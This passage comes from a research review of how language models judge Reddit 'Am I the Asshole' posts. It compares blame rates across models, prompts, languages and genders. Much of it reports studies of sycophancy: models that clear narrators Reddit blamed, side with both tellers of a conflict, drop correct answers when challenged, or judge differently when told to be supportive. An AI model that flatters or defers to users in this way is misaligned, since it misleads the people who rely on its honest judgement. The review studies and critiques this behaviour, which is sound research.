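Neither YTA figure is a typical rate, because of how the researchers chose the items. The selection also exaggerates the shift towards NTA. GPT-4.1 had blamed the narrator on half of these items, far more than it normally does, so some of its verdicts would probably change to NTA under any new prompt.

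A second difficulty is that free-form advice has to be converted into a verdict. According to the methods section, GPT-4.1-mini did this, though a note elsewhere in the paper names Gemini. On a set of 59 answers, the classifier agreed with one human rater 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, with kappas of 0.36 and 0.47. The two humans agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. The classifier did much better when it only had to decide whether the answer blamed the narrator, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.90.

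Its most obvious error was to find no verdict too often, in 40% of the validation answers compared with 15% to 19% for the human raters. It must therefore have missed some mild criticism of narrators. But even if all of the 21.0% of answers without a judgement had really been YTA, the YTA share would have been only about 30%, still below 38.2%. The more reliable two-way split also points to greater leniency. Without instructions, 775 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to clearing them, and 100 changed the other way.

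The no-instructions test is the closest of the four to ordinary use, since few people give a chatbot five definitions before describing a conflict. It suggests that the verdicts in these experiments are stern partly because the models were asked for a verdict. The YTA shares combine all four models, so we don't know whether one developer's model remained stricter than the others without instructions to judge.

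### Reasoning models

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering still changed some of their verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 items to four such models under the three sets of instructions that ask for a verdict. The overall flip rate was 19.4%, ranging from 17.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 22.9% for Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

Comparing each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same developer is more useful. The table shows how often each model gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions.

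| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 67.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, 69.2% |
| DeepSeek | V3, 58.6% | R1, 61.3% |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B, 59.6% | QwQ-32B, 64.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, 58.9% | o3-mini, 78.4% |

The Anthropic and DeepSeek pairs give the fairest comparisons because each reasoning model is built on the ordinary one. In those pairs, reasoning helped by less than three points. OpenAI's two models differ in more than reasoning, and the choice of items puts GPT-4.1 at a disadvantage, so the gain of nearly 20 points probably overstates what reasoning contributed.

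Verdicts were less consistent when models checked their own conclusions. When a model's visible reasoning included such a check under all three sets of instructions, its three verdicts matched 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Different models tended to hesitate over the same posts, so the most likely explanation is that difficult posts lead to both the checking and the changes of verdict.

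### Irrelevant stories before the post

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put an unrelated story before the instructions without changing the post. They used ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories. Examples include a person enjoying a quiet breakfast, someone untangling their hair after a party, and a drunk man grabbing someone's sleeve outside a train station. The instructions then continue with "Later, you are a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas."

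Shaw and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models, each with three or four billion parameters, on 250 posts from the seven-model study. They recorded the probability that a model assigned to each verdict, not just the verdict it chose. Adding the average probabilities for YTA and ESH gives these narrator-blaming rates.

| Model | No story | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
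| GPT-4.1 | 8.8% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 16.2% | 10.6% | 19.7% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (Meta) | 48.9% | 38.3% | 39.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3 4B (Alibaba) | 51.8% | 24.5% | 25.7% | 18.7% |

Gemma fits the paper's conclusion that unpleasant stories generally make models more disapproving, but Llama and Qwen3 do not. Both blamed the narrator less after an unpleasant story than after a pleasant one, and less after any story than after none. For Qwen3, the story's mood mattered less than its presence, since even neutral stories halved the rate at which it blamed the narrator. The paper's conclusion holds better for ESH verdicts alone, which became more common after unpleasant stories in every model, though the increase was not always statistically significant.

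Even without a story, Llama put about 28% of its probability on answers other than the five verdicts. Counting only those five raises the rate at which it blames the narrator to 67% without a story and 56% after an unpleasant one, so the rate still falls.

GPT-4.1's verdicts barely changed, and none of the differences from the no-story condition was statistically significant. It was the only large model in the study, so this stability may come from its size rather than from anything particular to OpenAI.

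Newer and larger models also seem able to ignore irrelevant remarks. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 200 dilemmas from outside AITA. Small talk about the weather did not affect any model's final advice.

Reversing the order of the arguments for and against an action reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, and the advice tended to favor the later argument. The order had a significant effect only when the arguments came in separate messages. Giving both arguments in one message instead of two reversed the advice in 10% to 24% of cases. Tennant and colleagues did not repeat identical conversations to measure how much the advice varies anyway, so some of these reversals may be noise. Still, someone who tells a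 model their story piece by piece might get a different answer than in the AITA experiments described so far, which all give the model the whole story at once.

### Rankings and rates

Rewriting a post changes many individual verdicts but has little effect on how often the models blame narrators overall. Across the eleven rewrites in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 5,426 verdicts changed towards blaming the narrator and 3,283 changed the other way. The difference is about 1.7% of the roughly 129,000 verdicts. Rewriting also raised the average agreement between two models by only 0.6 points, so their disagreements don't seem to depend on the exact wording of the posts.

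New instructions can change models' blame rates, and sometimes the gaps between models. On the contested posts, GPT-4.1 still assigned the least blame and Gemini the most under the debate instructions, with Claude in between. But most of the gap between Claude and Gemini disappeared, and a slightly different prompt might have erased the rest. In the distractor study, the ranking of the small models changed. Qwen3 blamed narrators more than Llama and Gemma did when there was no story, but less than either did after an unpleasant story.

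GPT-4.1's low ranking is the most consistent result. In the distractor study, it had the lowest rate of the four models whatever story came first. In the instruction tests, the researchers chose items so that GPT-4.1 answered YTA on about 25% of them, yet the four models together answered YTA on 38.2%, so Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen must have averaged about 43%. That average doesn't show that each of the three was stricter than GPT-4.1, and it leaves out ESH, but it fits the other results.

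How often GPT-4.1 blames the narrator is much less certain. It did so on about 9% of the posts in the distractor study and 15% of the contested ones, but nobody has measured its rate on a random sample without instructions. The free-form answers that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected could at least show whether the ranking holds in that format. Checking this would require counting how many of each model's answers blame the narrator, which is the one distinction the researchers' classifier makes reliably.

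## Posts where Reddit blamed the narrator, and conflicts told from both sides

GPT-4.1 judges most narrators not at fault (NTA), and DeepSeek-V3.2 does so for nearly all of them. A model with a high NTA rate may be lenient with everyone, including the other party, or it may favour whoever is asking. It may also accept the narrator's account of what happened. Only favouring the asker is sycophantic in the usual sense of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

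*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for this behaviour. One test uses posts where Reddit blamed the narrator, so a model that clears the narrator contradicts the community. Another, in the later version of the study, presents each conflict twice, once from each side, so a model that always supports the asker will contradict itself.

### Posts with the Reddit verdict YTA

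Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 2,000 posts with the Reddit verdict YTA and 2,000 with NTA. In the forced-choice format, a model could answer only YTA or NTA. In the free format, replies were unrestricted, and GPT-4o classified whether each one implied that the narrator had done anything wrong. The table shows how often, in percent, each model disagreed with Reddit's verdict.

| Model | Forced choice: cleared on YTA posts | Forced choice: blamed on NTA posts | Free reply: cleared on YTA posts | Free reply: blamed on NTA posts |
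|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18 | 47 | 26 | 37 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34 | 38 | 49 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 | 44 | 40 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 14 | 49 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45 | 15 | 46 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 5 | 36 | 21 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56 | 13 | 34 | 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65 | 21 | 38 | 34 |

On average across both formats, the models cleared 42% of the narrators whom Reddit had blamed. In the forced choice, Gemini 1.5 Flash cleared the fewest, while GPT-4o cleared about half.

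Gemini cleared only 18% of the narrators whom Reddit blamed, but it also blamed 47% of those whom Reddit cleared. It blamed 82% of the first group, so the gap between the groups was 35 points, compared with 43 for GPT-4o and 40 for Claude. Gemini therefore distinguished the two groups slightly less well than those two models did, and cleared fewer blameworthy narrators mainly because it cleared fewer narrators of any kind.

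The forced-choice results also support the ordering found on the contested posts, with OpenAI's model the most lenient of the three and Google's the strictest. Over all 4,000 posts, GPT-4o blamed the narrator about 27% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 65%. These results come from a separate research team that used different posts, different instructions and some different models.

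Half of ELEPHANT's posts have the verdict YTA, a far higher share than on the forum. If Reddit blamed the narrator on one post in five and the models kept the same error rates, GPT-4o would blame about 14% of all narrators, Claude 23% and Gemini 54%. Reddit would have cleared roughly 70% of the narrators Gemini blamed and about 30% of those GPT-4o blamed.

In the free format, GPT-4o cleared 36% of the narrators Reddit had blamed, and Claude cleared 46%. Gemini cleared the fewest in both formats, but whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's model cleared more depended on the format.

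The models blamed about 43% of all narrators in free replies and 41% in the forced choice, so free replies weren't more lenient overall, unlike in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's test without instructions. Part of the reason is probably that Cheng and colleagues deliberately counted a reply as blaming the narrator if it acknowledged any wrongdoing, even when most of it was supportive.

Cheng and colleagues also tried asking the models for direct advice, even if critical. GPT-4o then cleared 41% of the narrators Reddit had blamed, down from 52%, but blamed 10% of those Reddit had cleared, up from 5%. Llama 4 Scout cleared only 8% of the blamed narrators, down from 34%, but it blamed 77% of the cleared ones, so its verdicts became much harsher without becoming better overall. None of the six remedies that Cheng and colleagues tried, including further training on AITA posts, improved on the unmodified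 Claude or Gemini.

A model that clears a narrator Reddit blamed is not always wrong. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, showed 200 people posts from ELEPHANT's YTA set. Even on posts where both the top comment and a model had blamed the narrator, people said the narrator was not in the wrong 27% of the time. They would presumably have cleared narrators more often on less obvious posts. Gemini 1.5 Flash has the best score in this test because it cleared only 18% of narrators, but it may well be too strict by ordinary readers' standards.

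Isley and colleagues also collected free replies to the YTA posts from newer models. Of the roughly 1,900 posts with a usable top comment, Gemini 3.7 Flash agreed that the narrator was in the wrong on 975, GPT-5.6 Terra on 949, Claude Sonnet 5 on 869 and Llama 4 Scout on 350. Some of the remaining replies may have given a mixed verdict rather than clearing the narrator. The Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models were within about six percentage points of each other, without the large gap between Google and OpenAI seen in the older forced-choice results. We can't tell whether the new models are equally strict overall, because there are no matching figures for NTA posts.

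Those counts aren't directly comparable with the 2025 table. Llama 4 Scout, which appears in both studies, blamed the narrator in 51% of free replies to YTA posts in the first study but in fewer than 20% in the second. Since the model was the same, most of this difference probably comes from differences in prompting and in how its replies were classified.

### Rankings for tone and for facts

Cheng and colleagues describe GPT-4o as one of the most sycophantic models and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the least. Their description of GPT-4o rests less on its AITA verdicts than on its replies to 3,027 other requests for personal advice. They define social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face", meaning the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. For the advice requests, they measured it by whether a reply:

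- reassures the user emotionally
- uses indirect or hedged language
- suggests only ways of coping, not steps that would change the situation
- accepts the user's framing of the problem

Models showed all four behaviours more often than people did. They reassured the user in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people, and used indirect language in 87%, compared with 20%. On average across the four, Gemini scored 61%, while GPT-4o and all the Llama and Mistral models scored 83% or 84%. Claude was second-lowest on three of the four. Larger Llama and Mistral models scored about the same as smaller ones, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that later training matters more than size.

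Later work by Cheng's group covered eleven models. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) reports that this work found models affirmed users' actions 49% to 51% more often than people did. On AITA posts, the models affirmed the narrator in 51% of cases where the human consensus did not. These averages show that the behaviour is common, but not which developers' models do it most.

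The ranking reverses for factual sycophancy, which means giving up a correct answer because the user disagrees. In SycEval, a test by Fanous and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash was the most sycophantic model and GPT-4o the least. According to *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), SycEval challenges a model's answer with a scripted rebuttal and counts any change of answer as sycophancy. It therefore measures a model's reaction to a challenge, whereas ELEPHANT evaluates its first reply.

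A model can judge harshly at first and still change its verdict when challenged. Gemini 2.0 Flash often did this in the AITA debates, while GPT-4.1, which was more lenient, rarely changed its verdict. The debates used moral questions and newer models than SycEval, so they can't explain the SycEval result, but they show that both rankings could be right.

### Does warmth count as sycophancy?

Pulipaka and colleagues object that ELEPHANT counts acknowledging the user's feelings as sycophancy, so a model can lose points for warmth that the situation calls for. They imagine a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated over it. A good reply would say that the earth is round and also be kind about the humiliation. They warn that training models to avoid all such kindness may make them cold and dismissive.

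Pulipaka and colleagues' own test, FIGS, gives two separate scores. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help with a complaint. One score measures whether the model keeps saying that the missed deadline alone doesn't prove intent, unless the user produces new evidence. The other measures whether it acknowledges the team lead's frustration without exaggerating it. Under sustained pressure in ten-turn conversations, the eight models tested gave in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, responded coldly. The conversations don't ask for AITA verdicts, so they can't be used to compare blame rates.

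Isley and colleagues provide direct evidence for the objection. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite Reddit comments that blamed the narrator, so that the comments acknowledged the narrator's perspective and sounded less hostile. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the comments' sycophancy scores rose sharply, and almost every rewritten comment was scored as validating the narrator.

People also preferred the warmer versions of human comments, rating them 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. The difference was 1.7 points among those who thought the narrator was in the wrong, so the preference doesn't just reflect sympathy for the narrator's side. Rewriting the models' own replies changed ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because they were already fairly warm.

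Automatic scoring can also misidentify who is receiving the sympathy. In one comment that Isley and colleagues reproduce, a Reddit user answers YTA and tells the narrator that their sister has a right to grieve. ELEPHANT's original scoring marked this as validating the narrator. Klem and Peters found a related problem when two people checked GPT-4o's scores for newer models' replies. Among the replies on which both people agreed, they judged that 30% accepted the narrator's framing, while GPT-4o judged that 52% did. Cheng and colleagues had found much better agreement between GPT-4o and human raters in their own check, so the scoring may work less well on newer models.

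All this weakens the claim that GPT-4o was among the most sycophantic models. It used indirect language in 98% of its replies to the advice requests, but a model can criticise indirectly. Its forced-choice verdicts don't depend on phrasing, and by that measure it ranked third out of eight models for clearing narrators whom Reddit blamed.

### Verdicts for both tellers

The paired test uses only the verdicts, so it avoids the dispute over tone. It starts from a post where Reddit cleared the narrator and adds a version of the same conflict told by the other party. If a model answers NTA to both versions, the pair counts as moral sycophancy. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found this in 48% of cases across eleven models.

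Klem and Peters ran the test on four newer models with 1,000 pairs. They used each model through both the programming interface, which developers and most researchers use, and the consumer app. In both cases the model had to answer YTA or NTA without explaining. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each model answered NTA to both tellers.

| Model | Programming interface | Consumer app |
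|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 |

Gemini cleared both tellers least often in both columns, which fits the strictness of earlier Gemini models. But a low score doesn't show that a model judged the conflict consistently. The model could have cleared only the teller whom Reddit cleared, cleared only the other one, or blamed both. A model that always answers YTA would score zero. Klem and Peters don't report how often each outcome occurred, but it should be possible to count them from the responses they released.

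A very high score can likewise come from general leniency. DeepSeek-V3.2 cleared 91% of narrators on the contested posts. A model that cleared narrators at that rate regardless of what they wrote would clear both sides in 0.91 × 0.91, or about 83%, of pairs, which is almost exactly DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate through the programming interface. The match may be a coincidence, since the models, posts and instructions differ, but the calculation shows that a model could reach such a rate even if its verdicts didn't depend on who was asking.

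Klem and Peters switched off DeepSeek-V4-Flash's step-by-step reasoning, which may also have affected its results. Wang's *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* reports less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, than in ordinary models. That five-week project covered only one reasoning model, so it is only weak evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Flash would do better with reasoning turned on.

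### Apps and programming interfaces

ChatGPT's rate was more than twice as high in the app as through the programming interface, and Claude's was 16 points higher, but DeepSeek's was roughly half as high. Through the programming interface, DeepSeek's rate was far from those of the other three. In the apps, it was about the same as ChatGPT's and only five points above Claude's.

Chance can't explain these differences. Klem and Peters submitted every prompt to each app three times, and in 91% of cases a pair received the same classification all three times. Each app's rates varied by little more than one point between runs. Where the programming interface allowed it, setting the randomness to zero also left the main results unchanged.

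An app can add its own instructions, safety measures and memory, or route a request to a different version of the model. Klem and Peters couldn't tell which of these was the cause. They suggest that DeepSeek's reversal might partly reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in China, since consistent judgements can help people get along. But the same Chinese company provides both the app and the programming interface, so its cultural background doesn't explain why the two differ unless they are also set up differently.

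Added instructions can produce gaps this large. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different system prompts and ran the paired test on 1,591 pairs.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4-mini | Cleared both tellers |
|---|---|
| Put accuracy and independent judgement first | 19.4% |
| No added instructions | 24.6% |
| Be supportive and disagree only gently | 40.7% |
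| Put agreement and validation first | 62.7% |

The instruction to be supportive raised the rate by 16 points, the same as the difference between Claude's app and its API. Differences between apps may therefore come from the instructions a company adds for its product as well as from how it trained the model, though this result doesn't show that Anthropic's app contains such an instruction.

The accuracy instruction lowered the rate of siding with both tellers by only 5 points, to 19%, but on ELEPHANT's other questions it cut the share of replies that accepted the user's framing from 50% to 20%. This may be because instructions change how a model talks more easily than how it judges. It may also be that some of the remaining 19% isn't sycophancy, because in some pairs both tellers have a reasonable case.

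Research done through programming interfaces doesn't always understate sycophancy. Klem and Peters cite an earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, in which GPT-4o praised users more through the programming interface than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference. They also cite a review which found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies relied mainly on programming interfaces, so there is little evidence about the apps most people use. None of the newer studies, by Klem and Peters, Isley and colleagues, and Naveed and Fain, tested GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or 5.5, Gemini 4 or any Grok model, so they don't cover every current model.

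### Can both tellers be in the right?

Klem and Peters give an example in which a model cleared both narrators of the same conflict. In one version, a 15-year-old asks whether it was wrong to get mad at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out. By the forum's definitions, the two NTA verdicts contradict each other, because clearing the teenager means blaming the mother.

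But the two narrators are asking about different things. Someone could think that the mother was entitled to an evening out and the teenager was entitled to be annoyed, and on the forum they would answer NAH to both. The paired test allows only YTA and NTA, so a model with this view has to answer NTA both times, which counts as sycophantic. The pairs begin with posts on which Reddit blamed the other party, so answering NAH would mean disagreeing with Reddit, but not deferring to the user.

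The two narrators may also give different facts or describe the same facts differently. The mother calls the evening "much-needed" and says she spent it with coworkers, while the teenager mentions a sports bar. In the earlier airport example, the brother could write that his sister promised to take him and cancelled the night before, without mentioning that she was exhausted. A judge who saw only one account at a time could reasonably side with whichever sibling wrote it.

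This argument supports the verdicts but doesn't fully excuse the model. A careful reader knows that narrators choose what to include, and might notice that the brother never says why his sister cancelled. INFO would then be a better answer than NTA. A model that clears both siblings may be too trusting rather than too flattering, but either way, each can show the other a verdict in their favour.

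To find out whether the model favours the asker, researchers have to change who is asking and leave the facts alone. Isley and colleagues did this with 200 of the YTA posts. They rewrote each post about "Person A" in the third person, asked for a judgement of both versions, and compared how much fault the replies assigned to the narrator. Their score is

deference = share of posts where the first-person reply is softer + ½ × share where the two replies are equal

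A score of 0.5 means first-person replies were softer as often as third-person ones. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so they were no easier on narrators who told their own story. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means the share of posts where its first-person reply was softer was 12 percentage points higher than the share where its third-person reply was softer.

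The score measures only the balance between the two directions. A model that was softer on the asker in 30% of posts and harsher in another 30% would also score 0.5, even though its judgements would be very unstable. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, for instance, many verdicts changed when the posts were rewritten in the third person, though the instructions changed too.

The comparison also ignores differences in degree. In one post, the narrator called a friend's political opinion stupid. The first-person reply was a plain YTA, while the third-person reply called the behaviour only slightly wrong and defended much of the narrator's position. Isley and colleagues counted the two as equal because both criticised the insult. Counting degrees of blame would make this model look harsher towards the asker rather than more sycophantic.

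Asking Claude and Gemini to be more receptive to the user made both more deferential. Claude's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54. The scores barely changed, to 0.48 and 0.50, when each model wrote its reply first and then revised the wording while keeping the judgement. A model can therefore be warm and still judge independently, but simply asking for warmth can change the verdict too. Friendly instructions in an app could have that effect, although nobody has shown that they explain why the apps in Klem and Peters's study differed.

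Together, the two tests suggest that recent models clear both tellers more because they are lenient or accept the account they are given than because they favour the user. This is tentative, because the tests used different models and the third-person test used only posts where Reddit blamed the narrator. A better experiment would give the same model both tellings of each conflict, each in the first and third person, with all five verdicts available. A lenient model would often answer NAH to both tellings. A model that accepts the account it is given would answer NTA to both, even in the third person, while one that favours the user would do so mainly in the first person.

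## The same posts in Chinese and with the parties' genders changed

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that rewording posts in English changed many individual verdicts but hardly affected how often models blamed narrators overall. Two other groups kept the conflict the same and changed either the language of the post or the genders of the people in it. Both changes shifted some models' overall rates of blame.

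### English and Chinese versions

Li, Kang and De Bie (2025) collected 847 top-rated AITA posts from 2018 to 2025, translated them into Chinese with DeepSeek R1, and asked five models to judge both versions. Their four-page workshop paper, *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, reports early results. Their follow-up, *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), gives fuller figures for the same posts and adds eight more models.

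The models had to answer either that the narrator acted like an asshole, which covers both YTA and ESH, or that the narrator did not. Reddit had blamed the narrator in 54% of the posts, far more than is usual on the forum, so the rates below are useful only for comparing models and languages.

The table gives the follow-up's figures for the original five models, in percent. Its English rates are within half a percentage point of those implied by the workshop paper.

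| Model | Blamed in English | Blamed in Chinese | Change (points) | Posts with a different verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.5 | 61.0 | +9.5 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 43.4 | 31.3 | −12.1 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42.7 | 44.8 | +2.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.1 | 24.1 | −13.0 | 23.4 |
| o4-mini | 32.2 | 34.2 | +2.0 | 17.0 |

DeepSeek and Qwen were much more lenient in Chinese, and Gemini was stricter. Claude and OpenAI's o4-mini changed by about two points, which is within sampling error for 847 posts.

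The order of severity partly changed in Chinese. Gemini was the strictest in both languages, and Claude stayed between Gemini and o4-mini. But DeepSeek fell from second place to fourth, and Qwen replaced o4-mini as the most lenient. The drops for DeepSeek and Qwen were larger than eight of the ten gaps between pairs of models in English. The gap between the strictest and most lenient models nearly doubled, from 19 points in English to 37 in Chinese.

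Claude's overall rate of assigning blame was stable across the two languages, but its verdict differed on 15.6% of individual posts. The changes mostly cancelled out, with about 9% of posts moving towards blame and 7% away from it. Li and colleagues ran each version once, so we can't tell how many of these verdicts would have changed if Claude had judged the English posts again.

Seven of the eight additional models were also more lenient in Chinese. Across all thirteen, the average drop was about six points. The four largest drops, of 12 to 24 points, were all in models from Chinese developers: Baidu's Ernie, Moonshot's Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. But GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was nearly six points stricter in Chinese, so a developer's home country doesn't reliably predict the direction of the change.

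### Reasoning in Chinese

In the follow-up's Chinese versions, the post was in Chinese and the instructions also told the model, "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese." To separate the effects of these two changes, Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of post language and reasoning language on nine models that write out their reasoning. They report that changing the reasoning language shifted a model's blame rate by 7.2 points on average, while changing the post's language shifted it by 3.5.

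The rates in the paper's appendix don't match these averages. Averaging them in the same way gives about 11 points for the reasoning language and 7 for the post's language. The appendix also shows Grok 4's blame rate rising by 19 points when only the reasoning language changed, although the paper reports elsewhere that this change affected 12% of Grok's verdicts. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of figures, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

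The results partly support the idea that reasoning in Chinese makes models more lenient. Gemini and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and neither became more lenient. But Claude did reason in Chinese, and its blame rate barely changed. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick write no reasoning before they answer, yet their blame rates fell by 15 and 7 points.

Some of the effect may come from the instruction to be a native Chinese speaker. Li and colleagues tested this on 30 stories by telling three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. The share of Ernie's verdicts that differed from its English ones fell from 50% to 37%. Claude's share fell from 11.5% to 7.7%, a difference of about one story.

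One of the paper's examples suggests that changing the language may also change the setting a model assumes. The narrator's sister and brother-in-law are staying with her after losing their apartment to medical debts. The narrator's husband is uncomfortable that the couple showered together, so she asks them to stop. In English, the model blamed the narrator for imposing a needless restriction on guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, it cleared her on the grounds that homeowners can set basic rules and shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese family culture. Nothing in the original post indicates that the family is Chinese. Someone who asks in Chinese might want local customs taken into account, so a change of verdict isn't necessarily a mistake.

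### Did the translation change the story?

The translation instructions asked for natural, colloquial Chinese, with cultural adaptation where appropriate. In examples from Li and colleagues, YouTube clips become videos on the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, and a text message becomes a WeChat link. In another example, about a sister-in-law who lives with her mother, the Chinese version says she is around sixty and "lying flat", slang for giving up on effort. Neither detail appears in the quoted English passage, and both could make a reader more sympathetic to the narrator.

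Two of the paper's authors, both fluent in English and Chinese, checked a random sample of translations and concluded that they preserved the meaning and moral framing. They don't say how large the sample was. In a stronger test, Li and colleagues used Google Translate instead of DeepSeek for the translations, and the average drop in blame shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

They regard the two results as close, and the difference is not statistically significant. But its confidence interval runs from about zero to 7.4 points, so DeepSeek's translation could account for most of the original drop or almost none of it.

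*One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which did not focus on AITA, used scenarios written separately in each language and still found substantial differences in models' moral judgements. Translation therefore can't be the only reason models judge differently across languages. But scenarios written separately may describe different conflicts, so these results don't show how a model would judge the same conflict in two languages.

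### Four gender combinations

*Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution* (Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2026) uses 11,270 posts that each involve the narrator and one other party, and for which at least 70% of Reddit's voters agreed on the verdict. GPT-4o rewrote each post into four versions, one for each combination of male or female narrator and male or female other party.

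Four models then answered YTA or NTA. They were instructed to answer YTA whether only the narrator or everyone was at fault, so the YTA share equals the narrator-blaming rate. The table shows this rate in percent, with the narrator's gender first in each column heading.

| Model | Man, man | Man, woman | Woman, man | Woman, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 20 | 30 | 20 | 29 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 23 | 13 | 21 |
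| Llama 3.1 70B | 7 | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The last model is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1, so it may not judge posts the way DeepSeek's main models do. The study includes no model from Anthropic or Google.

Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of changing one person's gender from male to female while keeping the other's the same. The next table shows the resulting change in the blame rate, in percentage points, and the odds ratio, which is the number by which the gender change multiplies the odds of blame.

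| Model | Other party becomes a woman | Odds ratio | Narrator becomes a woman | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | +9.4 | 2.7 | −1.1 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 mini | +8.1 | 9.2 | −1.6 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +3.8 | 8.1 | −1.0 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +2.6 | 3.5 | −0.9 | 0.74 |

GPT-5 mini's odds ratio of 9.2 describes the change in its odds of blaming the narrator on a single post, after allowing for how blameworthy each post looks to begin with. It doesn't mean that the model blamed narrators nine times as often overall. If GPT-5 mini had a 10% chance of blaming a narrator, making the other party a woman would raise it to about 51%, but a chance of 0.1% would rise only to 0.9%. On most posts the model was so unlikely to blame the narrator that even a large increase in the odds changed few verdicts.

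Many of the individual changes are probably due to chance. When GPT-5 mini judged unchanged text five times, 90% to 93% of its verdicts matched its most common one. But chance should produce changes in both directions about equally often, and when the other party was changed to a woman, 2,263 of GPT-5 mini's verdicts moved towards blaming the narrator and only 447 moved away.

### More than leniency towards women

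The models judged female narrators slightly more gently than male ones, but the other party's gender mattered much more. They were more likely to blame a narrator of either gender for the same conduct if it affected a woman. This is what Sharma and colleagues mean when they say that the pro-female pattern is not just leniency toward female narrators.

Every model blamed narrators more often in conflicts between two women than in conflicts between two men. For GPT-5 mini, the rates were 21% and 14%. This suggests that the models favoured women more as the other person in the conflict than as the narrator, because equal favour in both roles would roughly cancel out when both people were women.

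In one post, a narrator refuses to move near a partner's university because the degree seems unlikely to justify the extra rent and debt. All four models cleared a male narrator whose partner was a man. When the partner was a woman, GPT-5 mini, Llama and Qwen blamed him. GPT-5 mini faulted both people in its explanation, so it would presumably have answered ESH if all five verdicts had been available.

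Leniency towards women may still explain part of the larger effect, if models are also lenient towards women they aren't directly judging. Sharma and colleagues asked the models to rate the other party in 15% of the posts. On a ten-point scale, the models rated women 0.3 to 0.5 points more reasonable than men and 0.3 to 0.6 points less responsible for the conflict. A model that excuses the other party may put more of the blame on the narrator. These ratings came from a separate prompt, so they don't show what caused the verdicts.

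In romantic conflicts, changing one person's gender also turns a same-sex couple into a different-sex one, or the reverse. When Sharma and colleagues looked only at 6,855 clearly non-romantic posts, the other party's gender still had a significant but smaller effect in all four models. Llama's odds ratio fell from 8.1 to about 4.2. The effect also persisted when they told GPT-5 mini, Llama and Qwen to answer as people from each of 19 countries.

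### Did the rewriting change the story?

Crowd workers rated 100 of GPT-4o's rewrites as natural and coherent, and found almost all of them internally consistent. In a separate check of 50 rewrites, the other party always had the intended gender, but the narrator had it in only 92%. Such errors would slightly weaken the measured effect of the narrator's gender, but they are too rare to explain why the other party's gender affected blame rates about three to nine times as much.

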